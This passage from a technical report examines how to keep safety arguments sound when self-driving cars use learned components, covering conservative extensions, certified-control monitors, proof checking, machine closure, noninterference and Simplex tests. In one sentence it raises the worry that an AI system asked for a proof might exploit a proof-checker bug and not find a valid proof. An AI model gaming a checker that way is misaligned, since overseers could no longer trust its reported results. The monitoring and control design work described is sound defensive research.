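| Matcha | 0.77 | 0.53 | 90 |
| MDMapper | 0.69 | 0.50 | 81 |
| LogMap | 0.76 | 0.56 | 21 |
| LSMatch | 0.83 | 0.41 | 2 |

Agent-OM uses large language models to organise the whole matching process, and it had the second-highest number of violations. Matcha uses smaller language models. LogMap, which repairs its links with logical reasoning, had far fewer violations than either. A system can also have few violations because it finds fewer links. LSMatch had only 2, but it missed more than half of the reference links, partly because it didn't try to match properties.

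A language model can also judge links that another program proposes. In *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2026) use one to decide only the cases that LogMap flags as uncertain. The combination came second overall in a 2025 biomedical test. They measure how often the model's judgments agree with the reference links, but an accurate set of links can still have bad consequences when the links are combined.

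*Consistency Is Not Coherence* (Rovai, 2026) gives an example using two ontologies, IES and HQDM. IES is a UK standard for exchanging information in defence and national security, and HQDM underlies the UK's National Digital Twin. Rovai started with 13 hand-curated links between them and read each as an exact equivalence. The combined ontology was consistent, so it passed the check that most projects run. But it contained 218 violations, and 100 classes, including "Witness", could no longer have any members.

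All 100 empty classes came from a single link to a class in HQDM that could have no members even before the matching, because of an error in HQDM itself. Pointing the link at a broader class solved the problem. To remove the other violations, Rovai made four more links one-way, replacing "A and B are the same" with "every A is a B". The final set had no violations or newly empty classes and kept eight exact equivalences.

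Rovai also ran LogMap's repair function on the ten links between classes. The result again had no violations, but the repair made every link one-way in the same direction and so lost five equivalences that were safe to keep. One of the remaining links implies that every activity in HQDM is an "entity" in the sense of IES. IES treats events and entities as separate but has no axiom to enforce this, so the check did not detect the error. A repaired set can therefore pass the check and still contain false links.

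The matching programs did worst where the two ontologies use one word differently. In IES an "event" lasts for some time and has participants, while in HQDM it is an instant. LogMap and LogMapLt treated the two kinds of event as equivalent, as did both language models that Rovai tested. The language models answered 6 and 7 of 12 questions correctly, but they were two versions of the same model, so this is little evidence about language models in general. With LogMap's link, the combined ontology implies that every activity in HQDM is instantaneous.

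Rovai's experiments also show that checking links one at a time isn't enough. Linking "entity" in IES to "material entity" in a third ontology was harmless by itself but emptied 101 classes when three other links were in place. Two sets of links that each pass can also fail when combined, as the components sharing the symbol y did, so Rovai checked the combined set again.

### Why high confidence does not help

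The confidence values that programs attach to their links are a poor guide to which links are very likely to be correct. Five of the seven programs in the conference test, including Agent-OM, gave every link a confidence of 1.0, although 36% of Agent-OM's links were not in the reference set.

Accurate values would not solve the problem either. Suppose a system has 100 link rules, each true with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the theory probably contains at least one false axiom, and nobody knows which. To be 99% sure of the whole set, the engineers would need to be about 99.99% sure of each rule.

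If the rules aren't independent, the probability that all of them are true could be higher or lower. If they can only fail together, say because they all depend on the same camera, that probability is still 0.99. But if the engineers know that exactly one of the 100 rules is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, the probability is zero even though each rule is 99% likely to be true. A proof can use any number of axioms, and the doubts about each one can add up without appearing anywhere in the proof.

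Often "99% reliable" instead means that the rule gives the right answer in 99% of cases. L is then false as an axiom, because it applies to every case. A car that checks the road ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a 1% error rate means 360 errors an hour. If another instrument reports the true distance during one of these errors, the theory becomes inconsistent.

The percentage also depends on where the car drives. Suppose the score is high for 99% of clear roads and 5% of blocked ones. If the road is clear 90% of the time, a high score is right in about 99.4% of cases. In a city where the road is clear only half the time, a high score from the same network is right in about 95% of cases. Applying a figure measured on test roads therefore assumes that the roads the car will meet are clear about as often as the test roads were.

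The engineers could add a probability to the rule and write "when y ≥ 4, the road is clear with probability at least 0.95". This is still a new claim about the world that they have to support with evidence. But the rule no longer proves Clear, so before the car may go, somebody has to decide how large a risk of a blocked road is acceptable.

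## What a component is good for if it adds no safety claims

Since a useful link rule breaks conservativity, an engineer may wonder why anyone would want a component that passes the test. The objection runs as follows:

1. A conservative component proves no safety claim that the core does not already prove.
2. A safety argument consists of safety claims.
3. So a conservative component contributes nothing to the safety argument, and there is no reason to install it.

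Premise 1 is true by definition, provided that Γ contains all the safety claims. Premise 2 is ambiguous, because "safety claims" could mean everything the core could prove in unlimited time or only what somebody has actually proved. The conclusion also assumes that a component is worth having only for what it adds to the safety argument. That assumption is the easiest to reject, because people also want components that help the car reach its destination.

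### A network that only proposes

Replace the link rule L with

P: y ≥ 4 → Proposed

Proposed is a new proposition for a network output that means "carry on". The core keeps its axiom Go → Clear. T + D + P is a conservative extension of T, because in any model of T we can set y to N(s) and make Proposed true. This satisfies both new axioms without changing any old symbol. As with D, the certificate remains valid if the core's owners revise any axioms outside arithmetic.

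Suppose the engineers program the car to go only when the theory proves both Proposed and Clear, and to brake otherwise. The reading s goes to the network, and a second instrument measures d directly.

| s | d | Proposed proved? | Clear proved? | The car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35 | yes | yes | goes |
| 3 | 35 | no | yes | brakes |
| 7 | 5 | yes | no | brakes |
| 3 | 5 | no | no | brakes |

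The network decides whether the car moves when the road is clear, but has no influence when the road is blocked, because the core proves ¬Go from d = 5. A network with random weights would also pass the conservative extension test, but the car would keep braking for no reason, so training still matters for performance.

The engineers could also write the program's behaviour as an axiom, "if Proposed and Clear, then Go". The theory would then prove something new, that the car goes whenever s ≥ 5 and d ≥ 20, so the extension would no longer be fully conservative. But the theory would still prove nothing new about d, s and Clear alone, because we can always make Go true exactly when Clear is true and s ≥ 5.

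Aircraft already use this division of labour. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex, highly optimised controller alongside a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The simpler controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. The Simplex architecture generalises this arrangement. Its high-performance controller can be a neural network, and a verified controller takes over when the system reaches the edge of the region from which the verified controller can still recover.

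Jackson and colleagues consider this insufficient for cars, because perception is harder than control. Everything in the table depends on the instrument that supplies d. If its software treats every snowflake as an obstacle, the car stops in the snow whatever the network proposes. If the software ignores small reflections, it may miss a motorcycle. They want a monitor to be simple enough to verify, to step in only when necessary, and to prevent accidents in a wide range of conditions. They argue that a monitor that does its own perception can't do all three. A network that only proposes therefore doesn't help with the hardest part of the task, establishing that the road is clear.

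### Shorter proofs of old theorems

Some of a theory's theorems have no proof short enough for anyone to write down. An extension that adds no theorems in the old vocabulary can still give some of them much shorter proofs.

Daoud and Pakhomov (2026) define this gain precisely in *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*. Let f be a function on the numbers. T₂ has an f-speed-up over T₁ if there is a sequence of sentences, each provable in both theories, such that the size m of the shortest T₂-proof grows without limit along the sequence and, from some point on, every T₁-proof of the same sentence has size at least f(m).

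The logician Pavel Pudlák proved a theorem of this kind about PA and ACA₀, a conservative extension of PA that adds sets of numbers. For every fixed k, ACA₀ has an f-speed-up over PA, where f(x) is a stack of k twos with x at the top. For k = 3, f(x) is 2^(2^(2ˣ)).

The proof uses two axioms of ACA₀ that *Classical Predicative Logic-Enriched Type Theories* (2009) lists. One provides a set for every property that arithmetic can express. The other allows induction only for sets. Call a number n "good" if there is a set that records which arithmetical sentences with at most n logical symbols are true. ACA₀ proves that 0 is good, and that n + 1 is good whenever n is. It can't prove that every number is good, because the definition of "good" refers to sets in a way that arithmetic can't express, so the first axiom doesn't provide a set of good numbers on which to use induction.

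ACA₀ can still prove very quickly that some enormous numbers are good. A number x has level 1 if adding 2ˣ to any good number gives a good number. 0 has level 1, because adding 2⁰ = 1 to a good number gives a good number. If x has level 1, so does x + 1, because adding 2ˣ twice is the same as adding 2ˣ⁺¹. If x has level 1, then 2ˣ is good, because 0 is good.

We can define level 2 from level 1 in the same way, then level 3 from level 2, and so on. Because 0 has level 5, it follows that 1 has level 4, 2 has level 3, 4 has level 2, 16 has level 1, and 65,536 is good. Starting with 0 at level 6 shows that 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits, is also good. Each definition is only about twice as long as the one before.

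If N is good, ACA₀ can prove that no proof of 0 = 1 from PA has fewer than N symbols, because every line of such a proof would be true. PA proves this too, but for large N its shortest proof has at least N^ε symbols, where ε is a fixed positive number. Even if ε were only 1/100, this bound would be a 198-digit number for N = 2^65,536.

The gain comes from the general statement that n + 1 is good whenever n is, which PA cannot express. *truth and speedup* gives a similar explanation for theories of truth, where proofs become shorter mainly because the larger theory proves a generalisation that the smaller one cannot.

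Large speed-ups also occur in much simpler theories. Daoud and Pakhomov compare two sets of axioms for whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. Both prove the same theorems, but one includes induction, while the other has a separate axiom about remainders for each prime number. With induction, the shortest proof that every number can be divided with remainder by every positive number up to 2^(2ⁿ) has length at most polynomial in n. Without induction, every proof of this must use the axiom for some prime p above 2^(2ⁿ⁻¹), and that axiom has more than p symbols. For n = 7, that is more than 18 billion billion symbols.

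A conservative extension does not necessarily make proofs much shorter, though. *A non-speedup result for the chain-antichain principle over a weak base theory* (Kowalik, 2025) lists well-known conservative extensions whose proofs can be translated back into the base theory with only a polynomial increase in length.

The definition of a network belongs in this group. Replacing each defined symbol with its full expression can make a proof exponentially longer, as the example of y₃₀ showed, but a better translation avoids this. If T + D proves an old formula φ, we can treat y as a variable and prove in T that, for every y, if y = N(s), then φ. Taking y to be N(s) gives φ. If each unit of the network has its own definition, we can remove the definitions one at a time, starting with the last, and the proof grows only polynomially. So although Pudlák's theorem refutes the general claim that a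 conservative extension can't help with proofs, it gives no reason to expect short proofs from D. A learned component is more likely to help by searching for proofs that use the core's own axioms.

### Letting the controller find the evidence

Jackson and colleagues use this idea to overcome the limits of ordinary monitors. In their design, called certified control, the main controller sends the monitor a proposed action and a certificate, which is evidence that the action is safe. This certificate concerns one situation on the road, not a whole theory. The sensor signs each reading cryptographically, so the controller can choose which readings to present but cannot forge any.

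Their main example uses LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with laser light. Each reading shows that nothing blocked the straight line from the scanner to the point that reflected the light. The monitor checks that

- every point in the certificate is at least the car's stopping distance away
- the points extend to the edges of the lane, and from the bottom to the top of the area that must be clear
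- the gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a fixed size

There is no obstacle wider and taller than these gaps in the lane within the stopping distance. Such an obstacle would have blocked the line to at least one of the points, making that reading shorter.

In snow, the controller has to filter out the reflections from snowflakes, which it identifies because they have few neighbours. The monitor doesn't depend on how the filter works. If the filter wrongly removes the points from a large enough obstacle, a gap appears and the monitor rejects the certificate. A filter error can therefore stop the car unnecessarily, but it can't make the monitor miss an obstacle of the size it is meant to detect.

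Jackson and colleagues tested the design on a one-tenth scale car, using confetti as snow. The monitor accepted certificates when the road behind the confetti was clear. They then used plastic cables to represent fallen branches and altered the controller so that it wrongly discarded thin obstacles. The monitor rejected the altered controller's certificates. Jackson and colleagues give no failure rates, and the controller contained no machine learning, so the test supports the principle more than its use with a neural network.

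The monitor had 32 lines of code, while the controller had 2,162, including the libraries it used. The researchers proved by hand that the monitor's code performs the intended checks. They also proved the geometric lemma behind the argument about gaps, and checked it with an automated prover for up to 99 points. Chow, Richmond and colleagues' earlier account of the work, *Certified Control*, reports certificates of about 3 kilobytes that the monitor checked in tens of milliseconds. One setting ruled out obstacles at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 miles per hour. This is enough to rule out a car ahead, but not a motorcycle.

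In this report's terms, the core would contain the assumption about LiDAR and the rule that leads from suitable readings to Clear, so it already proves δ → Clear for each suitable set of readings δ. The controller adds no axiom, but it finds a suitable δ among thousands of readings, and the monitor confirms that the rule applies. The car then has a proof of Clear that does not depend on the controller's judgment, whereas L would have made the network's output a premise. Readings are still facts about the world, so the argument depends on the sensor, the signatures, and nothing interfering with the monitor. The test car did not yet sign its readings, although timing experiments suggested that signing would take little more than a millisecond per 100 points.

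The method works best when the evidence has a simple physical meaning, although a LiDAR certificate can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. Chow and colleagues also built certificates for lane markings, in which the monitor compares the controller's proposed lines with the camera image. They trust these less because a lane marking is a social convention, not a physical obstacle. Sunlight on a concrete barrier, for example, can look like a painted line. They added a check that the LiDAR points along the line lie on the ground, but the program that finds the ground is unverified and has to be trusted.

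### A proof of 17 million lines

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Mathematicians had sought a proof since 1859. The hypothesis states that every number at which the zeta function equals 0 has real part 1/2, apart from the known cases −2, −4, −6 and so on. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

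Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared a day later and certified that the proof is correct. It reports four checks:

1. The formal statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
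3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing the statement and importing only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted the exported proof, including Lean's kernel, the small program that must approve every proof.

Someone also has to check the axioms, because a file that added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom would compile and prove the right statement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. These state that equivalent propositions are equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty type, and that one can treat related objects as equal when forming a new type from them.

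The millions of lines therefore add definitions and proofs, but no assumptions. They prove nothing new in the sense of premise 1, because the Riemann hypothesis was a theorem of Lean's logic before anybody proved it. But a safety argument that needed the theorem could not have used it until November 2026. Premise 2 is thus false if "safety claims" means everything the core could prove. If it means what people have actually proved, the conclusion no longer follows from premise 1.

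Nobody had to understand the proof to trust it. Two days after the release, the 265-page guide for human readers in Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Checking the proof was also faster than reading it. One checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large machine.

That checker, con-leche, has been proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming set theory. Its developer, Breitner, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's kernel. Some people worried that an AI system asked for a proof might exploit such a bug instead of finding a valid one. Breitner had not seen any system do this unprompted.

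Checking the statement is often harder than it was here. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3, which fails when a = b = c = 0. The post also discusses a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement alone relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant definitions. Safety claims about a car may resemble the classification more than the Riemann hypothesis, which can be stated in one line once the zeta function is defined.

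### Hilbert's ideal mathematics

The idea of justifying a powerful tool by showing that it adds nothing goes back to David Hilbert, who distinguished "real" statements, such as x + y = y + x, whose instances anyone can check by calculation, from "ideal" mathematics, which reasons about infinite objects. According to Zach's *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, Hilbert proposed in 1921 writing classical mathematics as axiomatic systems and then proving them consistent by "finitary" methods, which avoid infinite objects.

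A proof of consistency would have been enough to justify using ideal mathematics for real statements. Like the "never" claims about software, real statements are Π₁ sentences, and a consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves no false Π₁ sentences. If finitary methods could prove an ideal theory consistent, they could also show that its real theorems are true, and so prove every real statement that the ideal theory proves. The ideal theory would then be conservative over finitary mathematics for real statements.

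Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that finitary mathematics cannot, in general, prove the consistency of an ideal theory that contains it. If it did, the ideal theory would prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. Conservativity also fails, because set theory proves the real statement that finitary arithmetic is consistent, which finitary arithmetic cannot prove.

Parts of Hilbert's programme survived. Logicians often identify finitary reasoning with primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a theory of the functions a computer can calculate using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start. The theory WKL₀ can also reason about infinite sets and proves many standard theorems of analysis. But Harvey Friedman showed that every statement it proves of the form "for every x there is a y such that ...", where a computer can check the rest, is already provable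 in PRA. WKL₀ includes a theory called IΣ₁, which Caldon and Ignjatović proved has a super-exponential speed-up over PRA. For these finitary results, the ideal methods add only much shorter proofs, which is what Hilbert wanted from them.

*Lévy–Montague reflection is Π^1_1-conservative over WKL_0* (Pakhomov, 2026) shows that one can add a further strong principle to WKL₀ without losing this conservativity. Pakhomov made extensive use of Anthropic's model Fable 5, which suggested the kind of construction the proof relies on. But the proof uses an uncountable object, and Pakhomov could reduce its assumptions only to PRA plus a statement about the reliability of a far stronger theory. Someone who accepts only finitary reasoning therefore has no reason yet to accept the result. An engineer could face the same difficulty if proving a component conservative requires stronger assumptions than the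 core does.

### Field's physics without numbers

Hartry Field applied the idea to science in *Science Without Numbers* (1980). He believed that numbers do not exist, so he had to explain why physics can use them so successfully. He described space-time directly, with relations such as "lies between", and claimed, in Tennant's summary in *more on conservative extension results*, that adding mathematics to this description yields no new physical conclusions. Mathematics would then be a convenient tool that physicists could in principle do without. Waszek, in *Epistemic gain*, asks why mathematics is so useful if it is dispensable, which is close to the objection at the start of this section. Speed-up theorems partly answer this question.

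Stewart Shapiro replied in 1983 that "no new conclusions" has two meanings. An extension is deductively conservative if it *proves* no new statements in the old vocabulary. It is semantically conservative if no new ones *follow* from it, where a statement follows from a theory if it is true in all the theory's models. The two coincide in first-order logic, by Gödel's completeness theorem. But Field used second-order logic to describe regions as well in his physics, regions being in effect sets of points, and no system of checkable proofs captures everything that follows in that logic.

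Field's space-time contains endless rows of equally spaced points, which can represent the whole numbers. The physical theory can therefore express its own consistency as a statement about points. The theory can't prove this statement, by Gödel's theorem, but set theory can, so adding set theory is not deductively conservative. The extension is still semantically conservative, because the statement is true in every model of the physical theory.

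Field (1985) answered Shapiro in *On Conservativeness and Incompleteness* and later repeated the main point in a mailing-list post, *conservative extensions of nominalistic theories*. Whether adding mathematics to a physical theory is conservative depends on what "adding" means. Under the physical theory's axioms, certain properties determine regions. Adding set theory is deductively conservative if those properties must be expressed in purely physical vocabulary, but not if they may also mention sets. The owners of a core face the same choice when they decide whether "induction for every property" covers properties defined with a truth predicate.

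Field's reply preserves conservativity by keeping the new vocabulary out of the old axioms. An engineer might prefer to allow the new vocabulary there, because the extra physical theorems in Shapiro's example are harmless. They already hold in every situation the physical theory allows, but a checker that tests deductive conservativity would still reject the extension.

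## What the certificate leaves unprotected

A certificate of conservativity compares two theories. It doesn't test whether either of them is true of the car. To see why this matters, let v be the car's speed in metres per second, and add two axioms to the core:

- 0 ≤ v ≤ 15
- The car brakes at 6 m/s².

A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v stops after v²/(2a) metres. At 15 m/s, that is 225/12 = 18.75 metres. Since Clear requires any obstacle to be at least 20 metres away, the core proves

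Go → v²/12 < d.

So whenever the car goes, it still has room to stop.

Now the engineers install a learned planner that chooses the speed, and on open roads it chooses 20 m/s. Stopping then takes 400/12 = 33.3 metres. If an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead and the car brakes at once, the car is still moving at √(400 − 240), or about 12.6 m/s (just over 45 km/h), when it hits the obstacle.

### When a theorem becomes false of the car

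If the engineers leave the planner out of the theory, the theory doesn't change, so it proves nothing new and the theorem above still has its proof. But the theorem is false of a car travelling at 20 m/s with an obstacle 25 metres ahead.

The core's theorems are true in every model of the core, but this car violates v ≤ 15, so it is not a model and the theorems need not hold for it. A guarantee about a running system requires that the axioms be true of the system and that the claim follow from them. Conservativity concerns only the second requirement. The model-theoretic version doesn't help either, since it covers only situations that the core allows.

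In earlier examples, such as the false axiom that passes the Π₁ test or the definition that ignores rounding, the error was in something the engineers had added. Here they added nothing to the theory, and an axiom that used to be true became false.

Suppose they do describe the planner, with the axiom v = P(s). This axiom is not a definition, despite its resemblance to D, because v is an old symbol with its own axioms. Let P(s) = 2s, so that the speed ranges from 0 to 20. Together with v ≤ 15, the new axiom implies s ≤ 7.5, so the sensor can never read above 7.5. The core does not prove this, so the extension is not conservative. Adding a reading of 9 makes the theory inconsistent.

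In that case the test gives a useful warning. But a planner that makes the car safer by always driving at 10 m/s also fails, because v = 10 is a new theorem too.

| Planner | Axiom added | Conservative? | Can the car always stop in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives at up to 20 m/s | none | yes | no |
| Drives at 2s | v = 2s | no | no |
| Always drives at 10 m/s | v = 10 | no | yes |
| Proposes 2s to a speed limiter | p = 2s | yes | yes, if the limiter works |

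In the last row, the planner's output has its own new symbol, p, and a limiter outside the planner keeps the car's speed at or below 15 m/s. The axiom v ≤ 15 therefore stays true whatever the planner outputs.

The certificate therefore depends on an accurate description of the interface, meaning every quantity in the core's vocabulary that the component can affect. Each core axiom about such a quantity is also an assumption about the component. The engineers can prove that the component satisfies it, as with the contracts for neural controllers, or they can install something that enforces it. A proof checker cannot find a quantity they forgot to list, because it uses only their axioms.

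### Adding a goal without adding restrictions

The axioms so far describe the car at one moment, but a planner's purpose concerns the whole trip. Suppose its designers promise that the car will eventually arrive. We have to consider sequences of states to determine whether this promise adds safety claims.

Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, treats a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states. A system that halts repeats its last state forever, so a finite run satisfies a property if repeating its last state forever does. Lamport uses two kinds of property, which Alpern and Schneider first defined precisely:

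- S is a *safety property* if a run satisfies S exactly when every finite initial part of it does. Any violation therefore happens at a definite point in the run.
- L is a *liveness property* if every finite run can continue in some way that satisfies L.

"The speed never exceeds 15" is a safety property, and "the car eventually arrives" is a liveness property. A liveness property alone rules out no finite run, but it can rule some out when combined with a safety property.

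*The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) introduced a condition that prevents this. In Lamport's later wording, S and L are *machine closed* if every finite run that satisfies S can be extended to a run that satisfies both S and L.

Machine closure is a form of Γ-conservativity in which Γ contains the safety properties. Suppose S and L are machine closed, and S ∧ L implies a safety property G. Then S alone implies G, for the following reasons:

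1. Take any run b that satisfies S, and any finite initial part p of b. Since S is a safety property, p satisfies S.
2. By machine closure, p can continue as some run b′ that satisfies both S and L.
3. Since S ∧ L implies G, b′ satisfies G. Since G is a safety property, p satisfies G too.
4. This holds for every finite initial part of b, so b satisfies G.

Lamport also proves the converse, using the property "every finite initial part of this run can continue in a way that satisfies S and L". This is the strongest safety property that S ∧ L implies, so every other safety property that S ∧ L implies follows from it, much as with a uniform interpolant. If S already implies this property, then S and L are machine closed.

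*Safety Liveness Decomposition and Machine Closure*, a mailing-list post by Lamport, gives an example that fails. Under S, a number x starts at 1 or 2, and each step doubles it or leaves it unchanged. L requires that x eventually equal 17. L is a liveness property, because any finite run could continue with a state where x is 17. But S allows only powers of 2, so no run satisfies both. S ∧ L is therefore contradictory and implies every safety property, including "x is always negative".

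A consistency check would find that problem, but not the one in Lamport (2019), *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*. In its example, x starts at 1, and each change multiplies it by a whole number from 2 to 7. The goal is for x to be odd infinitely often. The two requirements are consistent because multiplying by 3 forever satisfies both. But once x is multiplied by an even number, it stays even, so the two requirements together imply that x is always odd. This rules out multiplying by 2, 4 or 6, which S allows.

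### A planner that must finish its task

The same thing can happen to the car. Let S be the specification that the road may close at any time, that a closed road stays closed, and that the car does not move while the road is closed. Let L be the requirement that the car reaches the end of the road. If the road closes when the car is halfway along, the run so far satisfies S, but no continuation can satisfy both S and L. So S ∧ L implies that the road does not close before the car arrives.

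The designers meant to describe the planner, but they have added a claim about landslides and roadworks. If L is an axiom, anyone can use it to prove that the road ahead will stay open.

If L is only a target for the planner, no such claim follows. But once the road has closed, the planner cannot meet the target without breaking S. To be sure of satisfying both, it would have to know in advance which roads will close. Apt, Francez and Katz wanted to stop a scheduler from similarly "painting itself into a corner", a phrase repeated in *Preserving Liveness* (Abadi, Alpern and colleagues, 1991).

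Even a modest goal can add restrictions. In an example based on one of Lamport's, two programs share a printer. Each raises a flag, waits until the other's flag is down, prints, and lowers its own flag. If both raise their flags before either checks, they wait forever.

Suppose we add the goal that whenever a program can take its next step, it eventually does. Consider the moment when the first program has raised its flag and could start printing. If the second program raises its flag now, neither will ever print, so the first will never take the step it could have taken. The goal therefore rules out the second program raising its flag at that moment, although its code allows it. Adding the goal removes the deadlock on paper, but the programs are unchanged and can still deadlock.

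Lamport's remedy is a weaker goal called weak fairness, which requires a step only if it *stays* possible until the program takes it. Under weak fairness, the two programs can still deadlock, so the analysis reveals the fault. Lamport proves that goals of this kind are machine closed with S whenever S allows the steps they require. The program can continue any finite run by taking a required step whenever one is possible, rotating among them if there are several. If no required step is possible, it takes any other allowed step, or stands still if there is none.

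For the planner, a goal of this kind is "if the car stays able to move forward, it eventually does". This goal implies nothing new about the road. To prove that the car arrives, the designers must also state the assumption that the road stays open long enough, so that other people can question it.

Not every useful specification is machine closed. Dederichs and Weber argued that engineers should avoid those that are not, but Abadi, Alpern and colleagues thought this was neither desirable nor possible. They cited a specification of database transactions that is simple because it is not machine closed. They noted that ordinary proof steps, such as replacing abstract variables with concrete ones, can destroy machine closure. It therefore seems reasonable to require machine closure of the axioms that describe a component, but not of every goal its designers write down.

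Machine closure shows that a good continuation exists, but not that the planner will find it. And "eventually" sets no deadline. Lamport accepts that a program proved to terminate might take a billion years, but defends such proofs because a program that never terminates won't terminate soon enough.

The core allows 20 metres for a stop that takes 18.75, leaving 1.25 metres to spare. At 15 m/s, the car covers that distance in about 0.083 seconds, so it must start braking within that time. The requirement "the car brakes within 83 milliseconds of an obstacle appearing" is a safety property, because a finite run can violate it. Even if every speed the planner proposes is harmless, the planner may still affect whether the car meets this requirement.

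### Influence that the theory does not describe

Computer security has a stricter notion of leaving other parts of a system unaffected, called noninterference. One part does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence what the other later outputs. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) credits the notion to Goguen and Meseguer.

Let α be any sequence of actions by the core and the planner, and let α′ be the same sequence with the planner's actions deleted. Non-interference means that, for every α and every core action a, the output of a is the same after α as after α′.

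There are infinitely many histories, but Rushby gives conditions on single steps that cover all of them. The engineers first specify which states "look the same" to the core. For example, two states might look the same if they differ only in the planner's private memory. Three conditions are then enough:

- If two states look the same to the core, each core action gives the same output in both.
- If two states look the same to the core, they still do after the same action in both.
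- An action by the planner leads to a state that looks the same to the core as the one before.

If we run α and α′ side by side, they start in identical states. Each core action happens in both histories, so by the second condition the states still look the same to the core. Each planner action happens only in α, and by the third condition it does not change the core's view. At the end, the outputs are equal by the first condition.

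Neither this property nor conservativity implies the other. Suppose a programming error lets the planner overwrite the memory that stores the measured distance d. The planner then interferes with the core, but T + D is still conservative because the theory doesn't describe memory. Conversely, suppose a network runs on a separate computer and cannot affect the core's program, but the engineers add the link rule L to the theory. Then there is no interference, but the extension is not conservative.

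Strict non-interference is too strong for the whole car, because a planner that could never affect the speed would be useless. Rushby also studies weaker policies that allow influence only through named channels. In an encryption device, for example, messages may travel from the private side to the public network only through the encryption unit or through a bypass for the address headers.

The simple definition doesn't work for such policies, because deleting the private side's actions would change what the network legitimately receives. Rushby instead uses a definition by Haigh and Young, which deletes an action only if no later chain of permitted steps could have carried its influence to the output in question. In the car, a planner's proposal may influence the motor only if the monitor acts on it afterwards. Specifying what the monitor must do is a separate task, as Rushby says of the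 encryption unit. The engineers can still demand strict non-interference for the part of the core that decides whether the road is clear.

### Sharing a processor

Suppose the monitor and the planner take turns on one processor. The monitor needs 5 milliseconds and the planner usually needs 40, so the monitor finishes well within the 83 milliseconds available. On a crowded street, the planner takes 100 milliseconds, and the monitor finishes after 105. By then a car at 15 m/s has travelled almost 1.6 metres, and it needs 20.3 metres in total to stop. If the obstacle was 20 metres away, the car hits it at about 2 m/s.

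The car never exceeded the speed limit, and the monitor gave the right answer. The theory is still conservative, since its axioms don't describe how long a calculation takes. Deleting the planner's actions leaves the verdict unchanged but makes it arrive earlier, so the planner interferes only if we count the time of the verdict as part of the output.

Aircraft designers met this problem when they considered sharing computers. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) explains that aircraft traditionally had a separate computer for each function, such as the autopilot. Faults rarely spread, because the functions shared very little. A shared computer saves weight, power and money, but one faulty function might monopolise it and leave the others without service. Rushby requires a shared computer to contain faults as well as separate computers do.

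Delays can also arise when each program has its own processor. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, notes that merely accessing memory changes the state of the hardware. For example, programs may share a cache, a small fast memory that holds recently used data. If one program fills the cache, another has to fetch its data from slower memory. The remedies are to divide the shared caches between programs, clear each processor's internal state when it switches programs, and make every switch take the same time.

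Proving that these remedies work is harder than proving that memory is separate. The microkernel seL4 has a proof that rules out hidden communication through any stored data that the kernel handles. But *Time Protection* (2018) said that a complete proof against timing channels was beyond the formal methods of the time for any non-trivial system. Trustworthy Systems, the group that works on seL4, states on its *Time Protection* project page that the project's ultimate aim is verified time protection.

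Protecting a secret requires accounting for even tiny differences in timing, because an attacker can measure them. A brake only has to meet its deadline, so it doesn't matter if the planner delays it by a few microseconds as long as it still does. *Scheduling context capabilities*, a paper on seL4, sets this kind of requirement for processors that run programs of different importance: the system must guarantee the deadlines of the most critical programs without relying on the less critical ones.

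### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind and tested it on two machines. A hypervisor, a small program that runs directly on the hardware, divides one computer into two virtual machines. The "rich" one runs Linux and the neural network. The "safe" one runs a monitor and a simple backup controller, and it alone controls the motors. The hypervisor gives each virtual machine its own processor cores, memory and share of the cache, and reserves memory bandwidth for each.

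The first machine is a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps balanced upright at the end of a rotating arm. Its network has 769 parameters. The monitor calculates an instability index from the current angles and speeds. While the index is below 1, the backup controller should be able to restore balance. If the index reaches 1, the monitor switches to the backup controller, and it returns control to the network only when the index has fallen below 0.1. The monitor also checks that the network's outputs arrive on time.

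The second machine is a rover that drives along a corridor about 20 metres long with two turns. A laser scanner connected to the safe side measures the distance to walls and obstacles. As these get closer, the safe side limits the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops it.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Strong push to the pendulum | The backup controller restored balance, then the network resumed |
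| Timing of the pendulum's control loop, 10,000 samples | The slowest took 3.98 ms, with a limit of 4 ms |
| Cardboard box thrown in front of the rover | The safe side ordered a stop within 100 ms |
| Rover commanded to drive at a wall at about 3 m/s | It slowed and stopped without a collision |
| Simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands | The safe side limited the speed, and the rover finished the course |

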